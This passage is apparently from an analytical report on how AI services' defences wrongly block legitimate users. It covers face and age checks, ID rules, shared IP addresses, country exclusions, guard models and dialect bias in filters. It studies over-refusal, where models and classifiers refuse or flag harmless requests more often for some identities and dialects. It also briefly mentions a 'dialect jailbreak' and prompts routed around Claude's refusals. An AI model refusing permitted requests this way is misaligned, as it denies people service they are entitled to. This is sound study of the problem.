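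The results also omit how well each product caught fraud, so it is unclear from the rejection rates alone whether Hedgehog was stricter than the others or simply worse. Fatima and colleagues defend even the 10% error rate, arguing that visiting an office is less convenient and that checking only a name, birth date and Social Security number is more open to fraud.

GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants* announced a further analysis of which step caused the most false rejections and whether owners of newer or more expensive phones had fewer of them. GSA originally planned a peer-reviewed report for 2024, but Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reported that the final version would come in 2025. There is no sign that this fuller report had appeared by October 2026, and GSA has archived its announcement. Without the report,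 a defender cannot tell whether Dingo's gap came from the face matcher, the lighting of the selfies or the liveness test.

### Why laboratory error rates are much lower

Vendors often quote NIST's figures, which look far better. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that the best algorithm in March 2026 missed about one correct match in 500 when comparing two police mugshots. Its cut-off was strict enough to accept the wrong person only once in a million comparisons. Marmot rejected genuine people about 50 times as often.

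NIST's test covers only one step of an identity check: whether the algorithm matches two existing photographs. Even at that step, the error rate depends heavily on the pictures. When the same algorithm compares visa photos with kiosk photos, its error rate rises to about one in 30. A remote check may compare a small, old portrait on an ID card with a selfie taken at home.

The other steps then add their own failures. If each step's failure rate applies to the people who reach it, the rate for the whole check is

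whole-check rejection rate = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

where f₁ to fₙ are the failure rates of the steps. In a hypothetical check with four steps and an equally accurate face match for two groups, the result could look like this:

| Step | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Document capture | 4% | 8% |
| Authenticity test | 3% | 6% |
| Face match | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Liveness test | 3% | 6% |
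| Whole check | 9.9% | 18.9% |

A perfect face matcher would lower either total by only about 0.2 percentage points and would leave nearly all of the gap between the groups. A defender who chooses a product because its matcher did well in NIST's tests may be judging it on the step that matters least.

The product may not use one of the best matchers either. NIST had tested the algorithms used by only three of the five products in the GSA study. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reported that the latest matcher from Onfido, a commercial identity-check brand, ranked 178th in January 2026 for comparing visa photos with border photos, up more than 100 places. Old software is a further risk. Grother shows two pictures of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, that two algorithms from 2014 failed to match but two recent ones matched easily.

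### Face matching by demographic group

NIST's demographic results, last updated in March 2025, show much larger differences in false matches than in false rejections. A false match means the software takes two different people for the same person. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the top algorithm's false-match rate was 358 times as high for West African women over 65 (about one in 50) as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 (about one in 15,000). Across the ten best algorithms, the average false-match rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35.

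The most extreme ratios are the least certain, because they compare small groups and because mislabelled visa photos can look like false matches. The chief scientist of a leading face-recognition company told the Federation that his company sees a difference of only about 1.5 times between racial groups in practice, but nobody outside the company can check that estimate.

NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences found that false rejection rates often differed between groups by a factor of less than three, while false match rates differed by factors of ten to more than a hundred. NIST now calculates false rejection rates by comparing medium-quality airport entry photos with good portraits, and reports them by region of birth. These results would not show a difference between light-skinned and dark-skinned people from the same region.

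In a one-to-one identity check, a false match lets an impostor in, so the large ratios don't show that face checks turn away Black customers, although people often cite them as evidence of this. The person harmed is the one whose identity the impostor is using. A false match blocks an innocent user only when the defender searches for that user's face in a collection, such as one of people it has already banned. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, ran such a search for shoplifters from 2012 to 2020. Staff confronted customers and expelled some of them because of false matches, and US regulators found higher false-positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

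False matches can also lead to wrongful blocks indirectly. A defender who wants fewer impostors among West African women can require a higher similarity score from them, but genuine West African women will then be rejected more often. Requiring a higher score from everyone spreads the extra rejections over all users.

Official standards allow a fair number of false rejections. According to *Position*, NIST requires most US government identity proofing to have a false match rate of at most one in 10,000 and to reject fewer than 5% of genuine people. The EU's border system must reject fewer than 1% of genuine people, but may accept the wrong person up to once in 2,000 comparisons. Both sets of limits apply only to the face match.

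### Repeated checks: the Manjang case

Errors in face checks add up with repeated use, as they do with guard models. Consider a worker who takes one face check on each of 250 working days a year. If each check has a one-in-500 chance of falsely rejecting the worker, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false rejection in the year is 39%. If the chance per check is one in 30, the worker would expect about eight false rejections a year.

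Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxfordshire, began delivering for Uber Eats in 2019. Before couriers could work, the company's app asked them for selfies, which it checked with Microsoft's face-recognition software. In 2021 Uber removed him from the platform and told him it had found "continued mismatches" in his photos. He brought a race discrimination claim in an employment tribunal, and Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission and a couriers' union helped fund it.

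The Commission announced in March 2024 that Manjang had received an undisclosed financial settlement. Uber denied that automated face verification caused what it called his temporary loss of access, and said that its checks included human review. The case settled before a full hearing, so no tribunal decided whether the software worked less well for Black couriers. A single case could not have established an error rate. It does show how much harm a rejection can do when a person depends on the account for a living, and that a remedy can take about three years.

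### Estimating age from a face

Age estimation software uses a picture of a person's face to estimate their age or the probability that they are over a certain age, without comparing the picture with a document. The defender again chooses a cut-off. NIST calls it a false positive when a person below the age limit passes as old enough, and a false negative when an adult appears too young and is wrongly blocked.

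Defenders often set the cut-off well above the legal age. Under the Challenge 25 rule, anyone who looks younger than 25 has to prove they are over 18. To see the effect, suppose an algorithm is off by 3.5 years on average, and its estimates follow a bell curve centred on the person's true age.

| True age | Judged under 18 | Judged under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 68% | 98% |
| 20 | 32% | 87% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 13% |

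The higher cut-off stops nearly all 16-year-olds, but also most 20-year-olds and about one in eight 30-year-olds. If the algorithm has a bias that underestimates one group's ages by two years on average, it will put 25% of that group's 30-year-olds below 25, about twice the share in the table.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) is the first report from NIST's current tests of these algorithms, which NIST updates as companies submit new ones. NIST found early on that no algorithm was best overall, and that accuracy depended on image quality, sex, region of birth, age and combinations of these. An algorithm that did well for some groups could do badly for others. A defender therefore has to look at results for its own users, since the overall ranking may not apply to them.

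Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and differences between groups were both falling among the newest algorithms in the results of 15 May 2026. Innovatrics, for instance, brought its average error for East African men and women below 3.5 years. Dermalog had the lowest false-positive rate under Challenge 25, at 1.7%, plus or minus 1.0 percentage points.

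Onfido's algorithm wrongly judged adults to be too young at a false-negative rate of 6.0% for females and 12.8% for males. These were the lowest female rate and the second-lowest male rate that NIST had recorded, so even one of the best algorithms was about twice as likely to make this mistake with males. Biometric Update reports the rates without the ages tested or the cut-off used, so they are better evidence of a gap between the sexes than of how many adults a service would turn away.

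These tests use only photographs, so they don't measure how often ChatGPT's behaviour-based age estimate is wrong, or for whom. An adult who tries to correct that estimate with a selfie may fail again because they look young, and then need a document.

### Which documents AI companies accept

Users who have a document can still fail an identity check if the company does not accept it. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* and Anthropic both ask for an original, physical photo ID, but they differ on several points.

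| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents named as acceptable | Passport, driving licence, state or provincial ID, national ID card | The same, plus residence permits and US-style employment authorization cards |
| Issuing country | "Most countries" | Supported countries and territories |
| Excluded | Copies and scans, mobile or digital IDs, temporary paper IDs, student and employee cards | The same, plus Social Security cards and expired IDs |
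| After a failure | Several attempts, then a contact form | Retry or appeal only where offered; staff cannot override the result |

Anthropic also lists an expired ID as a reason for failure, so its practice on that point is probably the same.

The exclusions have a security purpose, since an attacker can alter a scan or a screenshot more easily than a card, but they also block some ordinary people. Someone who has lost a driving licence and holds a temporary paper one until the replacement arrives has no acceptable licence, and may have no passport. Someone with a government-issued digital ID but no valid card is in the same position, however secure the digital ID is.

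OpenAI accepts residence permits as ID, which could help a foreigner whose own country is not on its list. But its rules also require that "your country's government" issued the ID, which could mean the country of residence or the country of citizenship. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and warns that further attempts may lead to blocked access. A consultant who works for two clients could break this rule without intending to deceive anyone.

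The consequences of failing also differ. OpenAI says that people who do not pass can keep using whatever they already had access to, so they usually miss out on a more capable model or an extra feature. Anthropic can examine a user's verification record when reviewing an appeal, so a wrongly rejected person has a better chance of reaching someone who can see what went wrong.

Neither company's instructions include a false-rejection rate, overall or by group, and the GSA study's results cannot supply one. Anthropic uses the vendor Persona for its checks. The study does not name its vendors, but Persona was not among the six companies GSA was considering in 2023, according to Biometric Update. The study's participants also used identity cards from US states and territories, while Anthropic has to recognise documents from most of the world.

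The World Bank estimated that about 850 million people, roughly one in nine worldwide, had no official proof of identity in 2021. About half were children, and most lived in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. The adults among them, more than 400 million people, would fail any document check. Far fewer would face one from an AI company, since many also lack internet access or live where AI services are not available.

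For those who do go online, however, the World Bank's figure understates the problem. It counts people as having an ID even if the document has expired, has no photo or comes from a country the company does not support. A test like GSA's leaves them out too, because everyone who completed it had a card to photograph. To know how many legitimate users an identity check excludes, a defender has to count those who never start it as well as those it rejects. Even an accepted, undamaged document can count against its holder because of the nationality it shows, as some users with Russian passports have reported.

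## Checks on network address, location and nationality

A defender can estimate a user's location from their internet address before seeing any document. Defenders use addresses to limit traffic from sources that have sent abuse, and to block users in countries where they don't offer the service. The first use assumes that an address belongs to one person or household, and the second assumes that it shows where the user is, but either assumption can be wrong.

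### Many subscribers behind one address

A home router gives each phone and laptop in the house a private address and translates between these and the single public address that websites see. In carrier-grade address sharing (CGNAT), the internet provider does the same inside its own network, so many households reach websites from one public address. These subscribers didn't choose to share an address and usually don't know that they do, whereas people who use a VPN generally know.

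Providers share addresses among users because IPv4 allows only about 4.3 billion, which is too few. Giotsas and Fayed, who work for Cloudflare, explain that the largest blocks went mainly to organisations in North America and Europe decades ago, and that the registries that hand out addresses had run out by the early 2010s. Countries that came online later therefore have many more users per address. The ratio is highest in large parts of Africa and South Asia, and lowest in Australia, Canada, Europe and the United States. Sharing is also common on mobile networks, which many people in developing regions depend on. The newer IPv6 would end the shortage, but its adoption is slow.

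Suppose a defender blocks every address from which it has seen misuse, and one user in 1,000 is a misuser, as in the hypothetical service described earlier. If misusers are spread evenly, a legitimate user who shares an address with n − 1 others is blocked with probability

1 − (1 − base rate)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance of being blocked is about 0.3% for someone in a household of four and 39% for someone whose provider puts 500 subscribers behind one address. The second user is about 130 times as likely to be blocked, although misuse is equally rare among the people sharing each address.

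A rate limit, which caps how many requests an address can send in a given time, can cut people off even when nobody has done anything wrong. If the cap is 100 requests a minute and 50 of the 500 subscribers sharing an address send three each, the total is 150, which is 50% over the cap. Network engineers have warned about these effects for years. Ofcom, the UK's telecommunications regulator, noted in 2015 that blocking one shared address could affect a provider's "entire subscriber base".

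### What Cloudflare measured

Giotsas and Fayed published a study in October 2025 of how websites treat shared addresses. A web request does not show whether its address is shared, so they first had to identify the shared ones. From more than 9,000 measurement devices, they traced the route from a subscriber's connection to that subscriber's own public address. If the route passed through a range of addresses reserved for sharing among subscribers, the provider was probably sharing the public address. They also looked for abbreviations such as "cgnat" in the names that network operators give their addresses, and collected VPN addresses from public lists and by subscribing to VPN services. This gave them more than 200,000 addresses that providers shared among subscribers, 180,000 belonging to VPNs and similar services, and almost 900,000 with only one subscriber each.

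They used these examples to train a classifier on samples of Cloudflare's traffic. The main clue was how varied the traffic was. Hundreds of households use many kinds of device and visit unrelated websites, whereas a single machine scanning the internet may send as many requests that all look alike. The classifier was about 98% accurate on address blocks it had not seen in training. That figure depends on the researchers' own labels, which came from networks whose sharing left public traces, and accuracy may be lower on other networks.

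Shared addresses were rate-limited three times as often as unshared ones, although they did not send more automated traffic. Cloudflare scores each request for how likely it is to come from a bot. It labelled 4.8% of requests as bots at the median shared address and 4.7% at the median unshared one. The averages were 7% for shared addresses and 13.1% for unshared ones. Some unshared addresses sent only bot traffic, while most shared ones stayed below 15%.

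The same limit therefore does more harm on a shared address. Blocking a shared address with the average bot rate stops about 13 human requests for every automated one, while blocking an address that sends only bot traffic harms no human user. If the limits fall on crowded and less crowded pools alike, each person behind a shared address faces about three times the usual risk, and each limit can affect hundreds of people at once.

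The regions that rely most on address sharing include much of Africa and Central and Southeast Asia. African providers also put more users behind each shared address than providers elsewhere. But the threefold figure combines all countries, so the study does not directly measure how much more often African users hit a limit.

Cloudflare sells filtering and bot detection, and it was studying its own traffic. Giotsas and Fayed conclude that Cloudflare's bot detection withstands the bias and that the extra limits come from its customers' rules, which is a convenient result for the company. The result also relies on Cloudflare's own bot scores to identify humans. If those scores miss more bots on shared addresses, the customers' limits are better justified than they appear. The mechanism is well established independently of Cloudflare, but the factor of three comes from one company, and outsiders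 don't have the traffic logs needed to check it.

### Excluding a country

Some users are blocked because they are in a place that an AI company has decided not to serve. Anthropic gives legal, regulatory and security reasons for this in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). It argues that authoritarian governments such as China's can compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that such companies could use Claude to train competing models. In September 2025 it extended the exclusion to organisations anywhere in the world that are controlled by companies from unsupported regions, including through majority ownership.

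After other media reported the current rules on access to Claude as a new ban, the independent Russian news outlet Meduza summarised them in *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026). According to Meduza, the rules exclude people who are physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there, those companies' employees abroad, and companies controlled by people or organisations from such a region. Citizenship is not among the criteria. the-geek.ru's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026) interprets this to mean that a Russian who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local company may use Claude, but one who lives in Georgia and works remotely for a company registered in Moscow may not.

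The defender can't see most of these facts directly. A network address suggests a location but doesn't show who employs a person or who owns that employer. Anthropic has also required a phone number from a supported location, according to its *I am outside of Claude.ai's supported locations*. An emigrant whose only number is from an unsupported home country therefore could not log in, even from a country where the service is available.

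Banks have faced the same problem under sanctions. Artemchuk (2024), in *US banks block accounts of clients for attempts to make payments*, cites Russian media reports that large American banks blocked customers who tried to make payments from Russian addresses. The US rules concern people who are in Russia or habitually live there. A Russian lawyer called blocking accounts by address "overcompliance", meaning that it went further than the law required. A customer who visits relatives in Russia for a week could lose an account they need at home.

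*New Anthropic Policy* (2026) reports that a June 2026 order from the US Commerce Department barred everyone who was not a US national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably determine users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, including for Americans, to whom the order did not apply.

### The passport complaints

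An identity check shows a user's nationality. In October 2026, several people complained that Anthropic had closed their Claude accounts immediately after they uploaded a Russian passport. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available. He used Claude for work, and Anthropic had charged him for another subscription period two days before it closed his account. He said it gave no explanation. Russians in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences.

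One of them, in Georgia, published what he said was a letter from Anthropic's security team. According to the letter, staff had reviewed "a large number of signals" that violated the usage policy, and these led to the ban. The letter did not name the violation. Nobody has independently confirmed that the letter is genuine.

Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza reported them on 29 October, and its published policy does not mention nationality. A day later, Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone had caused the bans.

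Several reports suggest that Anthropic does not automatically ban users with passports from excluded countries. Some people with Chinese passports passed the check, although China is also excluded. UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* mentions users who passed with Russian driving licences. mosregtoday.ru's *Забанили после загранпаспорта* relays the story of a man who used Claude from inside Russia through a VPN and lost access after showing his passport. Anthropic restored his account about three hours after he appealed, without explaining the ban. If his story is accurate, neither having a Russian passport nor being in Russia was enough to keep him out on that occasion.

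The pattern may partly reflect who gets checked. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* reports that Anthropic asks for documents after suspicious activity and sometimes in spot checks. Many of the people who showed a passport were therefore probably already under suspicion, and some would have lost their accounts whatever document they used. One complainant also appears to have been in Russia, where the published rules exclude him.

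A lawyer quoted in Kommersant's *Нейросеть ввела паспортный контроль* (2026) thinks Russians are indirect victims of a wider effort against illicit access, not the targets of a campaign, because people in Russia have to use VPNs and unofficial payment channels. That could explain why Russians are banned more often, but it explains the case of the man in New Zealand less well. A screen might also treat a Russian passport as a sign that its holder is in Russia. Meduza reports bans on people who live outside Russia but have no residence permit where they live. If Anthropic assumed the man in New Zealand was in Russia, blocking him was a mistake under its own rules. He may also have had trouble correcting the mistake during the check, because Anthropic does not list residence permits among the documents it accepts.

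Users' reports can't show which explanation is right. AppleInsider.ru's *Меня заблокировали в Claude* describes how its writer lost his account although he always connected from the same Finnish address and paid with his own Uzbek card. Both countries are supported, and he concluded that location was not the reason. But a Finnish address can belong to a rented server or a home, and Anthropic may have known which his was.

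To find out whether holding a Russian passport affects the chance of a ban, Anthropic would have to look at the users it asked to verify, match Russian passport holders with others whose accounts showed the same signals beforehand, and compare the two groups' ban rates. Posts on Reddit and X don't show how many Russians passed without trouble or how many people of other nationalities failed.

### When hiding a location is evidence of misuse

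Anthropic has some reason to be suspicious of users who hide their location. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists in unsupported regions used Claude for research on viruses and toxins that could help to make medicines or weapons. One connected through a rented server in the United States and used an automatically generated email name. Others went through resellers that hid where their customers were. Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, but withheld the scientists' names and said it did not assert that they intended harm. It pointed out that scientists may not know what their research is for, and that most of the thousands who worked in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme did not.

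In the two toxin cases, Anthropic's biology classifier let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic says it banned the users for evading its regional restrictions. A scientist who asked the same questions from a supported country might have kept their account.

A hidden location is evidence of misuse only to the extent that misusers hide theirs more often than legitimate users do. Suppose that, in a country where the service is available, 80% of misusers hide their location and 10% of legitimate users do, for privacy or because their employer's network requires it. If one user in 1,000 is a misuser, learning that someone hides their location raises the probability of misuse from 0.1% to about 0.8%. In an excluded country, everyone has to hide their location to use the service, so doing so is good evidence that someone has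 broken the location rule, but the probability of more serious misuse stays at 0.1%.

Concealment is more informative when it isn't needed for access. In one of the biology cases, the developers of a reseller platform used a competitor's more permissive model for prompts that Claude would refuse, and tested that none of these prompts reached Claude. In another, a researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and of viral proteins vague in official progress reports. Neither step is needed to get around a regional block. Both can have innocent explanations, such as frustration with over-refusal or ordinary confidentiality, so they are better grounds for a closer look than for a conclusion about intent.

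Anthropic's figures suggest that innocent use is common. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A few had notable potential for harm, and the argument for excluding all the efforts is that a single success could be catastrophic. Whether banning the rest counts as a wrongful block depends on how the defender defines misuse, as with Fable 5's biology safeguards.

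Bans also do less to stop people who are willing to lie. The operator of the reseller platform regained access within days and was soon using subscriptions under new identities, whereas the man in New Zealand had shown a genuine passport in his own name.

A defender that enforces a location rule can at least record bans for breaking that rule separately from bans for misuse. If it counts them together, an excluded country will appear to have a high base rate of misuse because everyone who used the service there broke the location rule. A screen that learns from those records may then give higher suspicion scores to people from that country who have moved somewhere the service is available.

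## Guard models and refusals in AI assistants

Even after a user passes the network and identity checks, the AI model can refuse individual requests, or a separate guard model can block them. Both mechanisms respond to wording, which varies with a person's dialect, language and subject. They can therefore block some groups more often than others, even without any information about users' identities.

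### Trained refusal and separate guards

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it requests with the answers they want, some of which are refusals. They then have the model produce several answers to the same request and reward the ones people prefer. Asking people every time would be too slow, so they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences and score most of the answers. The resulting tendency to refuse is spread through the whole model. It has no cut-off that a defender can move, and changing it usually takes new instructions or more training. It can produce a flat refusal, a partial answer, a lecture, or a request for clarification that the user shouldn't have needed to give.

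A guard model takes a text and outputs a label or a score. Llama Guard 3, from Meta, labels text as safe or unsafe and sorts unsafe text into 14 categories taken from Meta's usage policy. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", for text whose safety depends on the context or the defender's policy, so the defender has to decide whether to block it. Other guard models return a score, and the defender chooses the cut-off. A defender can tighten, loosen or replace a guard model without retraining the main model.

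Guard models and the assistants they screen can treat the same request differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely over-refused benign requests. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, it helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison. Yet Anthropic gave its cyber safeguards a temporarily wider safety margin while it works to reduce the classifiers' false positives. A classifier may therefore block a security engineer's request for help that the model itself would give.

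Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 warns that the model's classifiers will still block some benign uses out of caution. They produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but trigger more often than those on Opus 5. A refusal rate measured on the model alone does not count these blocks. If a model wrongly refuses 0.2% of legitimate requests and its guard model independently blocks 2%, about 2.2% of legitimate requests are refused or blocked, eleven times the model's own rate.

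### Three misleading cues

Both mechanisms learn from examples and can pick up any feature that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones, even one unrelated to harm.

Words that name a group are one such feature, because hateful text usually names the people it attacks. A group's name is a useful warning sign in training if 70% of the training texts that mention the group are hateful. But if only 1% of what users write about that group is hateful, a screen that relies on the name will be wrong almost every time it flags a text.

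Unfamiliar spelling can also cause screening errors. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research by Deas and colleagues, who found African American English in only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. Automated quality and toxicity filters remove it disproportionately often. If spellings such as "sittin'" appear mostly in profane posts in a classifier's training data, the classifier may score a harmless sentence that contains them as suspicious. Refusal training can have the same weakness. The paper also cites a study by Mire and colleagues in which reward models were about 4% less accurate on African American English and often scored the standard variety higher.

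When a language is scarce in the training data, a classifier separates harmful from harmless text less well, so it wrongly flags more legitimate requests and misses more misuse. The screen in the hypothetical service described earlier caught 90% of misuse and wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate users. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, misuse must score about 3.9 standard deviations higher on average than legitimate use. Suppose that in a poorly learned language, legitimate requests score 0.4 standard deviations higher than in English and misuse scores one standard deviation lower. At the same cut-off, the false-positive rate would triple to 1.5% and the share of misuse caught would fall to 61%, so speakers of that language would get more wrongful blocks and less protection.

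### Stating an identity and writing in dialect

A 2024 study by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B multiple-choice questions preceded by short descriptions of the user. The models answered less accurately, refused more often and were more likely to sound condescending when the description suggested little education, poor English or an origin outside the United States. These models are now old, and people seldom introduce themselves this way. Haq and Saldías therefore tested whether models react to what users say about themselves or to how they write.

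The researchers took 2,219 prompts on gender, race, religion and politics from BOLD, a collection of sentence openings from Wikipedia. One was "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". They asked Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B, two open-weight models that anyone can download and run, to respond to each prompt in one short sentence. Each model received every prompt in six versions, which gave over 24,000 responses. In three versions, the user wrote in standard English and introduced himself as a Black, White or Singaporean man who works as a sales executive. In the other three, he gave no description and wrote the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singlish.

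Qwen never refused, so the results on refusals come from Gemma alone. Gemma failed to complete the task 1,743 times, but only 38 of these were outright refusals. The other 1,705 were what Haq and Saldías call soft refusals, such as requests for the full prompt.

| Version | Soft refusals | Share of prompts (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English, no description | 95 | 4% |
| African American English, no description | 116 | 5% |
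| Singlish, no description | 16 | 0.7% |
| Standard English, "I'm Black" | 630 | 28% |
| Standard English, "I'm White" or "I'm Singaporean" | 848 in two versions | 19% |

After adjusting for prompt difficulty, Haq and Saldías estimate that stating a Black identity raised the probability of refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with stating a White one. Stating a Singaporean identity lowered it by 1.8 points. They estimate a probability close to zero when the user states no identity and writes the instruction in dialect, an effect they call a "dialect jailbreak".

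Any self-description made Gemma much less likely to complete the task, and "I'm Black" had the largest effect. The refusal rate was 5% for African American English and 4% for plain standard English, so writing in the dialect did not reduce refusals. Most of the dialect's apparent benefit comes from leaving out the self-description. Only Singlish did clearly better than plain standard English.

It is also unclear how many of these failures come from safety training. The prompts were unfinished sentences, and a model that asks for the rest may have misunderstood the task. Of the 38 outright refusals, 15 followed a stated White identity, more than in any other version. But Gemma did treat the same text differently depending on the user. For 706 of the prompts, it completed the sentence in some versions but not in others. A Black user who has to repeat or explain a request more often bears a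 burden whether or not safety training is the cause.

The answers also changed in tone. Haq and Saldías used a classifier to score how negatively each answer portrayed its subject, from 0 to 1, and subtracted the score of the original Wikipedia text. Answers to users who gave no description of themselves were on average 0.023 more negative than answers to those who did. Compared with plain standard English, African American English added about 0.006 and Singlish about 0.016. When asked about the former US congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., the models told self-described Black and Singaporean users vaguely about "legal trouble", but told dialect writers that he had been convicted of corruption. The answers to dialect writers were less sanitised and probably more useful. The average differences are small, and a harsher tone is harmful only if it is undeserved.

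The experiment used a single instruction per dialect for every prompt, so it cannot separate the effect of the dialect from the effect of that instruction's wording. Haq and Saldías wrote the instructions with help from language models and checked them against linguistic descriptions, but native speakers did not write them. The printed Singlish instruction ends a clause with "leh" instead of the "lah" that the paper describes, and keeps the pronoun "I" that the paper says it drops. The text to be completed was in standard English. The models are also small, the task is one sentence long, and the experiment left out the guard models that commercial assistants add.

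Even so, the result for stated identity matters for assistants that store personal details. Haq and Saldías say they put the description of the user in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. An assistant may add stored details to the same place. A user who once mentioned being Black could then get worse service in later conversations without mentioning it again.

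### Dialect in image filters

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, August 2026), an audit of filters that screen requests to image generators, found that dialect can make wrongful blocks far more common. The researchers started with 2,216 harmful prompts and 2,400 harmless ones in standard American English, basing the harmless ones on captions of ordinary photographs. GPT-5.4 rewrote each prompt in five other varieties of English, for a total of 23,080 dialect prompts. The researchers then had another model translate these back and compared the results with the originals to check that the meaning had not changed.

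Three text filters screened all the prompts: NSFW-T, a small open-source classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's Moderation API, which other companies can use to screen text. Each cell gives the false-positive rate on harmless prompts, followed by the recall on harmful ones.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
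| Standard American | 15.6% / 71.6% | 3.8% / 37.3% | 0.2% / 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% / 88.1% | 8.1% / 52.4% | 0.1% / 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% / 76.1% | 2.8% / 45.2% | 0.2% / 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% / 74.1% | 8.6% / 41.9% | 0.3% / 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% / 69.4% | 1.3% / 34.6% | 0.2% / 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% / 73.2% | 6.5% / 41.7% | 0.2% / 25.4% |

NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts almost three times as often in Chicano English as in standard English, and twice as often in African American English. A prompt describing a boy jumping on a skateboard scored 0.05 in standard English and 0.92 in African American English, with a cut-off of 0.5 for flagging. Yet NSFW-T flagged harmless Jamaican prompts only half as often as standard ones.

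OpenAI's tool almost never flagged a harmless prompt in any variety of English, but it missed about 70% of the harmful ones in standard English and slightly more in most dialects, so its problem for dialect speakers is weaker protection. LatentGuard burdens legitimate users through its false positives, which more than doubled for African American and Singaporean English. Kim and colleagues also describe it as over-flagging harmful dialect prompts, but those flags catch actual misuse and aren't wrongful blocks.

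To test whether the filters reacted to dialect or just to unusual text, the researchers added random typos to the standard prompts until a language model's numerical representation of the text had shifted as far as it did for the dialect version. Typos changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate by less than half a percentage point, so that filter had learned to react to particular features of the dialects. Typos matched to African American English raised LatentGuard's false-positive rate by 3.1 points, compared with 4.3 for the dialect itself, so most of LatentGuard's penalty on that dialect could be a reaction to unfamiliar spelling.

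The recall figures help distinguish two problems within NSFW-T. In African American English, both its recall and its false-positive rate rose. If its scores follow bell curves, the filter separates harmful from harmless prompts about as well as in standard English, by 1.6 standard deviations in both, but gives all prompts higher scores. Moving the cut-off could therefore remove most of the excess false positives in African American English. Under the same assumption, the separation in Chicano English falls to about 0.9 standard deviations, so the filter has more trouble telling harmful and harmless prompts apart.

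Kim and colleagues also retrained the type of small language model behind NSFW-T on their own prompts. With only standard English in the training data, the false-positive rates for the dialects differed from the standard rate by 11.5 percentage points on average. The difference fell to 5.2 points when dialect prompts made up 0.5% of the training data, and to about 0.1 points at 1%. The training set held roughly 4,150 prompts, so about 40 dialect examples almost removed the gap, which is good evidence that a scarcity of such examples causes it. GPT-5.4 wrote both the training and the test prompts and presumably used the same few dialect markers throughout, so prompts from real dialect speakers would be harder to learn from. Results also varied widely between training runs when dialect prompts were very rare.

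On its own, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced about equally safe pictures whatever the dialect. PromptGuard, a safeguard that adds a hidden safety prompt to the user's text, pulled the picture away from the requested scene for about 20% of harmless prompts in standard English and 40% to 50% in the five dialects. This measure is rough because it counts any large loss of resemblance between request and picture, including ordinary drops in quality. Affected users get a worse picture and no notice, so a count of blocked requests would not include these errors.

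### Why the direction differs

The two dialect experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Haq and Saldías compare dialect mainly with a stated identity, while Kim and colleagues compare it with standard English. Relative to standard English with no stated identity, African American English slightly raised refusals in Gemma and greatly raised false positives in NSFW-T. The results do differ for Singlish, which lowered refusals in Gemma but raised false positives in two of the three image filters.

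Several differences could explain that exception. In the first experiment, only the instruction was in Singlish, while the second used Singlish for the whole prompt. Gemma is also a much larger model than NSFW-T and has probably seen more informal English, so it may recognize the request despite the spelling. Finally, Gemma's failures were mostly requests for more text, which the wording of a single instruction could easily prevent.

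The same dialect can also affect image filters differently. Jamaican English halved NSFW-T's false-positive rate but raised LatentGuard's by two-thirds, although both filters received identical prompts. A dialect's effect therefore depends on what the filter learned, and a defender cannot assume that a result for one filter or dialect applies to another.

### Requests that name a group

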